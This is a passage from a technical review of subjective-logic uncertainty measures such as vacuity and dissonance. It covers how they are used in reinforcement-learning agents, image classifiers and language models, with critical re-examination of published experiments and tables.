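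Puzzlingly, the road predictions got worse as the evidence window grew from 6 weeks to 38. Zhao and colleagues suspect that too few paths were available and that higher vacuity made this worse, but the longer window lowers the minimum vacuity from 0.25 to 0.05. Part of the increase in error may come from the targets. With 6 observations, the projected probability of congestion lies between 0.125 and 0.875, while with 38 it can range from 0.025 to 0.975, which leaves room for larger errors. That would not explain the drop in accuracy, though. Traffic patterns may also have changed over so many weeks.

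Guo and colleagues also rewarded an agent for certainty, but in their 2023 study they formed the opinion from a classifier's probabilities, not from the agent's own probabilities for its actions. The classifier sorts news posts into five intents and stays fixed throughout. The agent goes through a post of up to 20 words and decides whether to keep or drop each word. After every word, the classifier gives its probabilities for the five intents, and vacuity maximisation turns them into an opinion.

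At the end of the post, the agent receives

$$R = p_y + 0.5 \times (\text{share of words dropped}) + \beta \sum_t (1 - u_t)$$

where $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct intent and $u_t$ is either the vacuity or the dissonance after word $t$. The weight $\beta$ was 0.01 for vacuity and 0.05 for dissonance. Over 20 words, the certainty bonus could therefore reach 0.2 in one version and 1 in the other, so the versions differ in more than the measure they use.

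Guo and colleagues had three people label each of 1,500 posts, and they kept 20% of the posts, about 300, for testing.

| Version | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct intent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| With word selection, no certainty reward | 0.970 | 0.873 |
| With vacuity reward | 0.970 | 0.877 |
| With dissonance reward | 0.973 | 0.880 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from word selection. The vacuity reward left accuracy unchanged, and the dissonance reward raised it by 0.003, or about one post in 300. Both rewards lowered accuracy on rumours from 0.943 to 0.886, a difference of only about two posts. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so any of these differences could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues also report that both rewards let the agent drop more words while keeping 95% accuracy, which may be the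 more useful effect. They did not test an entropy reward, so any benefit could come from rewarding confident classification in general.

The dissonance reward has the same loophole here as in the path-finding study. If the classifier's probabilities equal the base rates, the maximised vacuity is 1 and the dissonance is 0, so the agent receives the full certainty bonus for complete ignorance. The other parts of the reward presumably kept the agent from exploiting this.

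Gao and colleagues describe two other reward designs. One rewards an agent for high epistemic uncertainty, rather than certainty, to make it explore. The other rewards an agent when its uncertainty matches the risk of a wrong prediction. Only the second makes the uncertainty itself more trustworthy. The path-finding and intent studies tested whether rewarding certainty improves an agent's results, but neither checked whether outputs with high vacuity or dissonance were wrong more often.

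### Opinions about which action is best

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and tries to find the best one. *Using Subjective Logic to Estimate Uncertainty in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, by Zennaro and Jøsang, comes closer to the warehouse robot's situation because the agent holds an opinion about its own actions. Each belief mass represents the belief that a particular action is best. The agent starts with a vacuity of 1 and chooses actions according to the opinion's projected probabilities, so the opinion doesn't have to be reconstructed from the action probabilities.

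When a reward beats the average reward of the best alternative to the chosen action, the best-performing version of the agent adds evidence for the chosen action in proportion to how far the reward exceeded that action's own average. On a standard test with ten actions, this agent eventually picked the best action more often than a simple agent that makes a random choice 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action that looks best.

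Zennaro and Jøsang then tracked vacuity and entropy on four problems, averaging over 500 runs of 1,000 choices each. In the easiest problem, the best of ten actions had an average reward of 10 and the others 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent solved it perfectly and its entropy became very low, but its vacuity stayed relatively high. In one of the hard problems, the best action had an average reward of 2 and the others 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The agent did only slightly better than guessing, yet its vacuity dropped quickly. An operator relying on vacuity would therefore have been inclined to trust the agent that performed worse.

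The evidence rule probably causes the fast drop in vacuity in the noisy problem. Suppose the agent adds half a unit of evidence for each point by which a reward exceeds the action's average, the setting that worked well in the first test. In the noisy problem, a lucky reward of 8 from an action that has averaged 2 adds 3 units. With $W = 2$, that alone would cut a new agent's vacuity from 1 to 0.4. In the easy problem, a reward of 10.5 from an action that has averaged 10 adds only 0.25 units. The amount of evidence therefore depends more on how far rewards exceed the average than on the number of trials. Zennaro and Jøsang acknowledge that the fast drop may be undesirable because outliers could cause it.

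The experiments did not track dissonance, but with two actions it can be calculated from vacuity and the action probabilities, because vacuity and dissonance add up to twice the probability of the less likely action. In the two-action problem, the average rewards were 0.2 and 0. Vacuity fell quickly, but the action probabilities levelled off far from 0 and 1, so dissonance must have risen. For example, if the probabilities settled at 0.6 and 0.4 with a vacuity of 0.05, the dissonance would be 0.75. Dissonance would have shown that the agent was still undecided between the actions, as the entropy did.

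*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures both kinds of uncertainty in the predicted reward of each action, rather than in the choice between actions. This works better when a robot has several equally good routes. If left and right both reliably earn the same reward, the robot can be certain about both rewards and still choose each direction half the time.

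*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) turns existing action probabilities into opinions so that a person's advice can change them. The agent has to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid, from one corner to the opposite one without falling into a hole. Before training, an adviser rates some squares from −2 to +2. Each rating becomes a yes-or-no opinion about whether moving to that square is a good idea. The experimenter either sets the opinion's vacuity or calculates it from the adviser's distance to the square.

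For the policy, they convert the probability $p$ of each move into an opinion with belief $p$, disbelief $1 - p$, vacuity 0 and base rate $p$. This is the dogmatic conversion, applied to each move as a separate yes-or-no question. A fusion rule from subjective logic then merges the policy's opinion about a move with the adviser's opinion about the square it leads to. Because the policy's vacuity is 0, the rule reduces to a change in the odds,

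$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \times \frac{b + u}{d + u}$$

where $b$, $d$ and $u$ are the adviser's belief, disbelief and vacuity.

In the example, the adviser gives a hole the lowest rating with a vacuity of 0.5, so $b = 0$ and $d = 0.5$. This halves the odds of moving there, from 1:3 to 1:6, and lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.143. After rescaling, that move has a probability of 0.16 and the other three have 0.28 each. A vacuity of 1 would leave the odds, and therefore the policy, unchanged. The adviser's vacuity thus controls how much the advice counts, but the policy's own vacuity is 0 before and after the merger.

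An untrained policy's equal probabilities rest on no evidence, so a vacuity of 0 describes them poorly. It also makes advice less effective for a new agent. Suppose the adviser gives the goal the highest rating, again with a vacuity of 0.5. With the dogmatic conversion, fusion raises the probability of moving there from 0.25 to 0.40 before rescaling. If the policy's opinion instead had a vacuity of 1 and a base rate of 0.25, the same fusion rule would raise it to 0.625.

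Dagenais and David tested the method on a lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of which were holes. The agent made 10,000 attempts and earned 1 point each time it reached the goal. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) repeated the test with new software and the same conversion. The table gives the average number of successes over 30 runs. Either a program that knew the map rated every square, or a person rated 5% of them.

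| Vacuity of the advice | Program, 2024 | Program, 2025 | Person, 2024 | Person, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 9,900 | 7,576 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 9,686 | 4,657 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 7,974 | 1,718 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 5,094 | 1,360 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 1,503 | 629 | 1,109 |
| No advice | 607 | 698 | 607 | 698 |

Advice clearly helps, but the table gives little evidence about whether vacuity does. The program's ratings followed the true map, and the person giving advice in the 2025 study was one of the researchers and also had full information. Setting a higher vacuity therefore discounted good advice and could hardly have improved the results. A fairer test would include some wrong advice and check whether a higher vacuity on the doubtful ratings protects the agent from it.

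The 2025 study reports that the gains over the unadvised agent are not statistically significant when the vacuity is 0.6 or more, but this cannot be true of every comparison. Each run scores between 0 and 10,000, which limits how much the scores can vary. With 30 runs on each side, averages of 5,094 and 698 give a t-statistic of at least 4.2 however the scores were distributed, and about 2 is enough for significance. The claim is plausible for the smallest gains.

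### Warnings from a policy's own outputs

None of these experiments tests whether an agent's action probabilities show that it is somewhere unfamiliar. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tested this for the entropy of those probabilities in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*. They trained agents on four Atari games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, then checked whether each uncertainty score could separate scenes in the agents' own play from later levels that the agents had never reached.

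They also tested a disagreement score, which measured how much the raw outputs for the actions varied among several partly different sub-models within each network. The sub-models came from either dropout or Masksembles, a newer method that replaces dropout's random patterns of switched-off units with a small, fixed set of patterns. The table gives AUROCs, and its first two rows show the best result among the methods tested.

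| Warning score | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the action probabilities | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Largest action probability | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Disagreement, Masksembles | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement, dropout | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Entropy and the largest probability both perform about as well as guessing. Bykovets and colleagues offer two reasons. Two actions may get equal probabilities simply because they are equally good, and PPO often includes a bonus for spread-out action probabilities, so the entropy depends partly on the size of that bonus.

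Both reasons also apply to vacuity and dissonance when they are computed from action probabilities alone. Maximised vacuity could do better only if it captured a signal that the two standard scores missed, and these results give no evidence of one.

Measuring uncertainty through disagreement can lower an agent's scores. The Masksembles agents scored lower than ordinary ones on three of the four games, for example 1,856 points against 2,405 on Ms. Pac-Man. An ensemble of four separate networks barely learned to play, scoring 123 points on Seaquest compared with 3,899 for an ordinary agent. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that the ensemble did poorly because its networks trained on shared experience, while PPO is designed to train each policy on its own.

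Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tested a score that does have the form of vacuity. They used a robot arm in a toy kitchen, controlled by a model that turns camera images and an instruction into a sequence of action tokens, which software then converts into movements. Their goal was to predict when the robot should ask a person for help. For each token, they recorded the entropy, the negative log-probability of the chosen token, and two measures borrowed from language-model research that treat the raw scores of the top $K$ tokens as evidence. One of these measures is a form of average entropy, and the other is

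$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (z_k + 1)}$$

This is vacuity with $W = K$ and the raw score $z_k$ as the evidence for token $k$. Unlike maximised vacuity, it depends on the overall level of the scores, which ordinary training does not tie to the amount of evidence. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a vacuity of 0.5, while scores of 9, 8 and 7 give 0.11.

Karli and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict, from the four measures for all the tokens in a step, whether the robot needed help. An expert had marked each step by whether the robot's action contributed to the task. They compared this network with a threshold on entropy, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. They collected 160 runs under familiar conditions and 469 with new object positions or unfamiliar objects.

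The table uses the F1 score, which is high only if most requests for help are justified and most steps that need help lead to a request. The last column, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, shows the score of a robot that asks for help at every step.

| Test conditions | Transformer, accuracy | Entropy threshold, accuracy | Transformer, F1 | Entropy threshold, F1 | Always asking, F1 |
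|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.887 | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.450 | 0.43 |
| New, after training on familiar runs | 0.686 | 0.499 | 0.532 | 0.562 | 0.60 |
| Mixed, after training on both | 0.802 | 0.499 | 0.731 | 0.555 | 0.56 |

The transformer works well when its training data resemble the test conditions. In new conditions, it finds only 43% of the steps that need help, and both it and the entropy threshold have lower F1 scores than a robot that always asks for help. The entropy threshold is hardly better than always asking in any of the three tests. In a separate analysis of timing, the transformer first asked for help after 5.6 steps on average in failed runs, compared with 6.9 for an entropy threshold, but it also interrupted successful runs more often.

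These results don't show that the vacuity-like measure helps. The transformer uses four measures instead of one, reads them token by token, and learns from labelled examples how to combine them. Karli and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to the sequence of measurements. The study does not include a transformer trained on the entropy sequence alone, which would show how much the other three measures add. It also does not measure dissonance.

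*Venture* (2026), a robot exploration system, recognises unfamiliar states with two separate networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the states the robot visits. The prediction error is large in states unlike those seen before, so it measures novelty. *Venture* combines this measure with the spread of eight sampled actions and an estimate of how well the policy is doing. It treats a wide spread as a sign of several workable solutions when the state is familiar and the policy is competent, and as a sign that the policy has not learned what to do when the state is new. These are the two explanations in the warehouse robot example, and the novelty measure supplies the information that the action probabilities lack.

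The missing comparison would be easy to run on agents like those of Bykovets and colleagues, which choose from a short list of actions. The experimenter would only need to save the vector of action probabilities for each familiar and unfamiliar scene, then calculate maximised vacuity, dissonance, entropy and the largest probability from it. A second test could switch to a safe fallback in the same number of states for each measure and compare the agents' scores.

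## Comparison with human disagreement and with image regions

Researchers can also check whether these measures are high where people are unsure, using datasets that record many people's answers to the same question. CIFAR-10H, for example, has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the images people disagree on are typically low-resolution ones in which the object could belong to several of the ten classes.

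Such disagreement signals ambiguity in the image, not a gap in the training data. If 25 people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 25 see a dog, adding sharp photographs of cats and dogs to the training data would not settle which it is. A network trained without overhead views of trucks, however, may lack evidence about such a view even when everyone labels it correctly. So dissonance should rise with human disagreement, but vacuity need not. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) similarly tests aleatoric uncertainty against people's labels and epistemic uncertainty against unfamiliar inputs.

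A match with human disagreement is weak evidence about what a score measures, because scores meant to capture different kinds of uncertainty can both follow it fairly well. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five networks on photographs of faces, each labelled with ten people's votes on the emotion shown. They compared scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Disagreement among the voters had a correlation of 0.657 with average entropy and 0.586 with mutual information, which is supposed to measure uncertainty from gaps in the networks' training.

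### Two rules for combining opinions

The most direct test of a vacuity-like measure against human disagreement is in Sulc's (2026) *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*. Sulc's image classifier has three evidence heads, which are separate output layers on one shared network. Each head outputs evidence for every class, and the usual formulas with $W = K$ turn this evidence into an opinion, consisting of belief masses and a vacuity. The classifier then merges the three opinions into one.

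For two heads, the conflict $\kappa$ is the total of all products of belief in different classes:

$$\kappa = \sum_{i \neq j} b_i^{(1)} b_j^{(2)}$$

If one head has a belief of 0.9 in cat and the other a belief of 0.9 in dog, $\kappa$ is 0.81. Dempster's rule, the standard one in Dempster-Shafer theory, discards this share and divides everything else by $1 - \kappa$ so that the masses sum to 1 again. Yager's rule, from *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* (1987), skips the division and adds the conflict to the ignorance mass:

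$$b_i = b_i^{(1)} b_i^{(2)} + b_i^{(1)} u^{(2)} + u^{(1)} b_i^{(2)}, \qquad u = u^{(1)} u^{(2)} + \kappa$$

The table applies both rules to three pairs of heads. In each pair, any mass not listed is the head's own vacuity.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Yager: vacuity | Yager: dissonance | Dempster: vacuity | Dempster: dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat 0.9 | dog 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
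| cat 0.1 | cat 0.1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| cat 0.45, dog 0.45 | cat 0.45, dog 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Under Yager's rule, two confident heads that contradict each other produce nearly the same vacuity as two heads with hardly any evidence. The merged ignorance mass mixes lack of evidence with conflict, which vacuity and dissonance are meant to measure separately. Sulc points out that the two terms of this mass, $u^{(1)}u^{(2)}$ and $\kappa$, can be read separately, but the experiments use only their sum. Dempster's rule followed by the dissonance formula would distinguish the two cases.

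*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) makes a related objection, that Yager's rule gives little help with decisions, and proposes assigning the conflict to smaller sets of outcomes. In the cat-and-dog case, a belief in "cat or dog" would preserve the information that neither head assigned belief to "truck". Sulc's network can't represent this because it allows belief only in single classes and in the set of all classes.

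Sulc chose Yager's rule mainly because it limits the size of the gradients used to train the network. Gradients measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Under Dempster's rule, dividing by $1 - \kappa$ makes them grow without limit as the conflict approaches 1. In Sulc's example, the largest gradient rises from 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 to about 5,000 at 0.9998. Under Yager's rule, it never exceeds 1.

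The drawback is that the result depends on the order of merging. Suppose two heads have a belief of 0.9 in cat and one has a belief of 0.9 in dog. If the dog head comes last, Yager's rule gives a vacuity of 0.89. If a cat head comes last, it gives a belief of 0.83 in cat and a vacuity of 0.16. The problem hardly arose in Sulc's network on CIFAR-10, where changing the order never changed the predicted class and the average conflict was only 0.022.

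### Vacuity and annotators' disagreement

Sulc trained the classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, without the human votes on each image. Its vacuity had a rank correlation of 0.278 with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes. With Dempster's rule, the correlation was 0.263, and the margins of error overlapped. When Sulc sorted the images into five groups by human disagreement, average vacuity under Yager's rule rose steadily from 0.008 to 0.043. Vacuity under that rule separated the most contested tenth of the images from the least contested tenth with an AUROC of 0.77.

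Ordinary networks achieve about the same correlations. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight standard image classifiers and compared their softmax entropy with the same votes. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35, with 0.275 for ResNet-18, which Sulc also used. The comparison is rough because the training differed, but it shows no visible advantage for vacuity.

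Singh and Pakrashi also found that all eight classifiers gave the same answer on 50.4% of the images even though the people were not unanimous. This figure overstates the mismatch, because a single dissenting vote out of about 50 counted as disagreement. But it shows why the correlations are low, since classifiers trained on single labels get no information about how many people would have chosen another label.

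The second test used ChaosNLI, a language dataset in which 100 people judged, for each pair of sentences, whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On 1,514 pairs, the correlation with human disagreement was 0.346 for both vacuity and energy, and 0.390 for softmax entropy. Average vacuity was 0.076 on the most contested quarter of the pairs and 0.036 on the least contested quarter. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the pairs in ChaosNLI were selected because earlier annotators had disagreed on them or models had departed from the majority label. The correlations therefore apply to mostly difficult pairs and might differ on ordinary text.

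Sulc accepts that vacuity is not the best measure for ranking inputs, but argues that Yager's version is easier to interpret. On the tenth of CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed most, average vacuity was 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's. However, an operator would still read 0.044 as near certainty, so Yager's version also needs a threshold set from test data.

Sulc suggests that the match with human disagreement arises because ambiguous images make the heads disagree, which raises $\kappa$ and so vacuity. But Dempster's rule ranks the images almost as well without ever adding $\kappa$ to vacuity. The heads also seem to disagree very little. When Sulc fed one head badly corrupted features, the learned weight that should discount an unreliable head fell only to 0.99995. Sulc suspects that disagreement between heads on a shared network is too weak a signal. As the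 last row of the table shows, $\kappa$ can be large even when two heads agree completely, if each is split between the same classes. Much of the conflict may therefore come from this split within each head, which entropy and dissonance already measure.

All the human comparisons come from a single training run, so their variation across runs is unknown. Sulc also did not compute dissonance, which by definition should match human disagreement better than vacuity does.

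### The same ignorance mass on unfamiliar images

Sulc used the same ignorance mass to detect unfamiliar images, this time with five training runs. The table gives the AUROC averaged over seven unfamiliar datasets, including CIFAR-100, house numbers and random noise.

| Score | Average AUROC | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity, Yager's rule | 0.860 | 0.055 |
| Energy, from the same network | 0.863 | 0.056 |
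| Standard evidential network | 0.895 | 0.031 |
| Vacuity, Dempster's rule | 0.912 | 0.012 |
| Ensemble of five networks | **0.954** | 0.002 |

Sulc computed the energy score from the raw outputs of the Yager network's heads. The near-tie between the top two rows therefore suggests that turning those outputs into opinions and merging them did not improve detection.

Dempster's rule did better, but by no more than the variation between runs of the Yager network. Sulc discounts this result because training with Dempster's rule needed a safeguard that keeps $1 - \kappa$ from falling below $10^{-8}$. That safeguard acts only when the conflict exceeds 0.99999999, so it should almost never matter if the average conflict is as low as the 0.022 measured in the Yager network. The two versions also classified familiar images about equally well, at 94.3%. Extreme conflicts do make Dempster's rule unstable,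 but these experiments give little sign that this harmed the trained network.

### Training on people's opinions

If labels from single annotators hide disagreement, one remedy is to train on all the annotators' answers. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) turns each answer into an opinion. An annotator who chooses "cat" with a stated uncertainty of 0.2 gets a belief of 0.8 in cat and a vacuity of 0.2. If that annotator is 50% reliable, a discounting rule halves the belief to 0.4 and raises the vacuity to 0.6. A fusion rule then adds up the evidence from all annotators, and the network learns to output the resulting opinion.

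If two fully reliable annotators choose cat and dog, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, the fused opinion has beliefs of 0.44 and 0.44, a vacuity of 0.11 and a dissonance of 0.89. Unlike Yager's rule, this method records disagreement as dissonance, so vacuity reflects only answers that are few, hesitant or unreliable. Vacuity still does not measure how much training data the network has seen. If nobody recorded the annotators' confidence or reliability, every answer has a vacuity of 0, and three votes produce the same target as three hundred votes in the same proportions.

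On simulated data with ten annotators of varying reliability, the fused opinions recovered the true label with an F1 score of 0.804, compared with 0.601 for a majority vote. Most of that lead disappeared when Vasilakes and colleagues first removed the unreliable annotators, with fused opinions scoring 0.872 and the majority vote 0.837. Among the methods that used annotators' answers, training on the fused opinions gave the best F1 score on only one of four real datasets, a set of medical sentences. None of the datasets recorded confidence, reliability and disagreement together, and the experiments did not test whether the predicted vacuity was useful.

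An inconsistent formula may also have limited the method's performance. Vasilakes and colleagues convert opinions to Dirichlet parameters with $\alpha_k = 2b_k/u + K a_k$, which uses a prior weight of 2 in the first term and $K$ in the second. With ten classes, a belief of 0.8 in one class and a vacuity of 0.2 should give that class a probability of 0.82, but these parameters give it 0.5. If the code uses the same formula, the targets for the ten-class image dataset were flatter than the annotators' opinions.

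*Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) trains an evidential output layer on the raw counts of ten votes per video clip. Its loss lowers vacuity only where the predicted proportions reliably match the votes on similar clips. This raised vacuity's AUROC for detecting mistakes to 0.64, from 0.51 when the network learned only from the vote proportions. Vacuity was still a poor basis for abstention. When the system answered 80% of the clips, its error rate was 24.1% if it declined those with the highest vacuity and 21.1% if it declined those with the highest predictive entropy. Wang and colleagues state that they do not claim the strength $S$ alone measures human disagreement or missing evidence.

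### Where in an image the uncertainty arises

A person who finds a photograph unclear can often point to the part that causes the trouble. Jeong and colleagues try to do the same for an evidential network with uncertainty activation maps. They start from an existing technique, FullGrad, which produces a map for each class showing how much each part of the image contributed to that class. After rescaling these maps to run from 0 to 1, they weight each by the class's belief mass and subtract the total from 1:

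$$u(x,y) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\, G_k(x,y)$$

Here $G_k(x,y)$ is the rescaled map for class $k$ at one point of the image. The vacuity map is therefore high wherever the image contributes little or no evidence for any class. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a cat with near certainty and a vacuity of 0.02. A blank wall behind the cat contributes nothing to any class, so its vacuity on the map is 1, even though classifying the photograph doesn't require more evidence about the wall.

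The dissonance map compares every pair of classes with belief above 0.1. For each pair, the formula simplifies to the smaller of the two classes' map values times the average of their belief masses. The final map is the average over these pairs, and it is bright where the same part of the image supports both classes in a pair. In the cat photograph discussed earlier, which the network split almost evenly between cat and dog, the bright area covers the face and upper body, where the two animals plausibly look alike.

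But the map's values don't depend on whether the two beliefs are balanced. Where both class maps are at their maximum, the cat photograph's beliefs of 0.35 and 0.37 give a value of 0.36. Beliefs of 0.85 and 0.11 would raise that value to 0.48, even though the dissonance of the whole image would fall from 0.70 to 0.22.

For the brain scan, the map marks regions where the signs of very mild and mild dementia overlap. Jeong and colleagues note that early stages are hard for radiologists too, but they do not compare the marked regions with regions radiologists chose. In a third example, a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist, the network assigned a belief of 0.47 to parachute and 0.33 to church because it had no class for statues. A person would find neither object ambiguous. The vacuity was only 0.21, so most of the uncertainty about an unknown object appeared as conflict.

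To evaluate the maps, Jeong and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their map values and recorded how the network's output changed. Across five datasets, deleting high-dissonance pixels first had a larger effect than deleting low-dissonance pixels first, by an average of 0.14 on their scale. For vacuity, deleting low-valued pixels first had the larger effect, by 0.17. This is almost guaranteed, because low-vacuity pixels are by construction those that contributed most to the network's beliefs.

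The choice of images also weakens the test. Jeong and colleagues used up to 200 correctly classified images per class, choosing those with the highest belief, which have the least uncertainty to locate. Only five handwritten digits and 33 brain scans had any dissonance, and none of those scans came from the very mild class in the example.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the method spreads the opinion about the whole image over its parts and does not form a separate opinion about each part. A dog's face might give a vacuity of 0.1 on its own and its half-hidden body 0.7, but the map cannot recover those values. Running the network separately on about 50 segments could recover them, but it would take about 50 runs per image.

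## Language models and the reproduction of published results

Vacuity maximisation is useless for a language model's next-token probabilities, because some token in the vocabulary nearly always has a probability close to zero. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the logits, the raw scores before softmax. Some fine-tune a model so that its logits for a few answer letters serve as evidence, while others treat the largest logits as evidence without changing the model.

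### Evidence for the answer letters

Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. They kept only the logits for the answer letters and converted each into positive evidence with the softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^z)$. The opinion follows from this evidence with $W = K$. For example, logits of 3, 0, 0 and 0 for A to D give evidence of 3.05, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69, so the vacuity is 4/9.13, or 0.44.

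The usual evidential loss never penalises evidence for the correct answer, so a model fine-tuned on a small dataset can become far too confident. Li and colleagues add an information bottleneck. The network outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$ for each logit, and training averages the loss over 20 random draws. A penalty then pulls every logit toward a mean of 0 and a spread of 1:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_k \left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 2 \ln \sigma_k\right)$$

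A large logit now has to improve the prediction enough to outweigh its penalty. The penalty pulls logits toward 0, but four logits of exactly 0 still give 0.69 units of evidence each and a vacuity of 0.59, whereas complete ignorance would be a vacuity of 1.

The bottleneck improved calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the average gap between the two for Meta's Llama 3 8B was 10.5 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, 8.3 after standard evidential training and 2.3 with the bottleneck. Accuracy was between 87.7% and 89% in all three cases. Other methods did better on two of the six question sets. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) still uses the method for calibration, tuning $\beta$ separately for each model and dataset.

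Calibration depends on the projected probabilities, so it doesn't test vacuity. To test vacuity, Li and colleagues checked whether it was higher on questions from other datasets than on OpenBookQA. They reported AUROCs of 0.926 on ARC-C and 0.948 on ARC-E, the hard and easy parts of the ARC science questions, and 0.855 on CommonsenseQA. A later reproduction cast doubt on these figures.

### The largest logits as evidence

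Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced LogTokU, the method that needs no training, in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. Their motivating example resembles the two stories about the warehouse robot. When they asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, the most probable first token of a name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. For a question about the future of the universe, the top probability was much higher, apparently because the model had learned only one hypothesis. Ma and colleagues argue that the logits contain the strength of the evidence but softmax discards it.

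For each token, LogTokU takes the $K$ largest logits $z_k$, with sum $Z$, and computes two scores:

$$\mathrm{AU} = -\sum_k \frac{z_k}{Z}\bigl(\psi(z_k+1) - \psi(Z+1)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_k (z_k + 1)}$$

AU is the average entropy of a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the logits. EU is vacuity with the logits as evidence. (The EU formula adds 1 to each logit to get the parameters and the AU formula does not, but this matters little when the logits are large.) High AU with low EU is supposed to mean that the model knows several good continuations, and high AU with high EU that it lacks knowledge. LogTokU does not include dissonance. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists LogTokU among the standard token-level scores, and Karli and colleagues used both formulas for the robot that asks for help.

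AU is less informative than its name suggests. Suppose $K = 10$, the largest logit is 20, and the other nine are 11. Softmax gives the top token a probability of 0.999, yet AU is 2.24, close to its maximum of 2.30. If all ten logits are 20, the top probability falls to 0.10, but AU rises only to 2.28. This is because softmax responds to the differences between logits, while AU responds to their ratios, and 20 is less than twice 11.

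EU is 0.078 in the first case and 0.048 in the second. Ma and colleagues multiply AU by EU to score a token, so the ten-way tie counts as more reliable than the near-certain choice. That suits their aim of not flagging a comma that many other words could replace, but it makes the score depend mostly on the overall level of the largest logits.

### A level that training does not fix

Softmax does not depend on that level. The table shows the opinion after a constant is added to the same three logits, calculated in two ways with $W = K = 3$. One uses $e^z$ as the evidence, and the other uses the logit itself, counting negative logits as zero.

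| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Vacuity, exponential evidence | Dissonance, exponential evidence | Vacuity, logits as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.013 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

With exponential evidence, adding a suitable constant to every logit can produce any vacuity between 0 and 1. This shift does not change entropy, since it leaves every function of the softmax probabilities unchanged, as *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) points out.

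Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows, so ordinary training doesn't determine that constant. Separately trained networks can produce very different logits but the same probabilities, so *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) normalises the logits first. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) removes the shared component from a finished model's output layer without changing its predictions, though models that squash their logits before softmax need it restored before that step. Such an edit would change a model's LogTokU scores but not its probabilities.

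Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) both produce probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but they argue that training still constrains the logits' overall level. They rewrite the ordinary loss as an evidential loss plus a term that restrains the logits. But this rewriting only adds and subtracts the same quantities. When every logit rises by 10, the second term cancels any change in the evidential loss, and the total stays the same. The gradient with respect to the logits depends only on the probabilities and the label, so it doesn't push the level up or down. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can influence the level, but it doesn't tie the level to the number of relevant examples.

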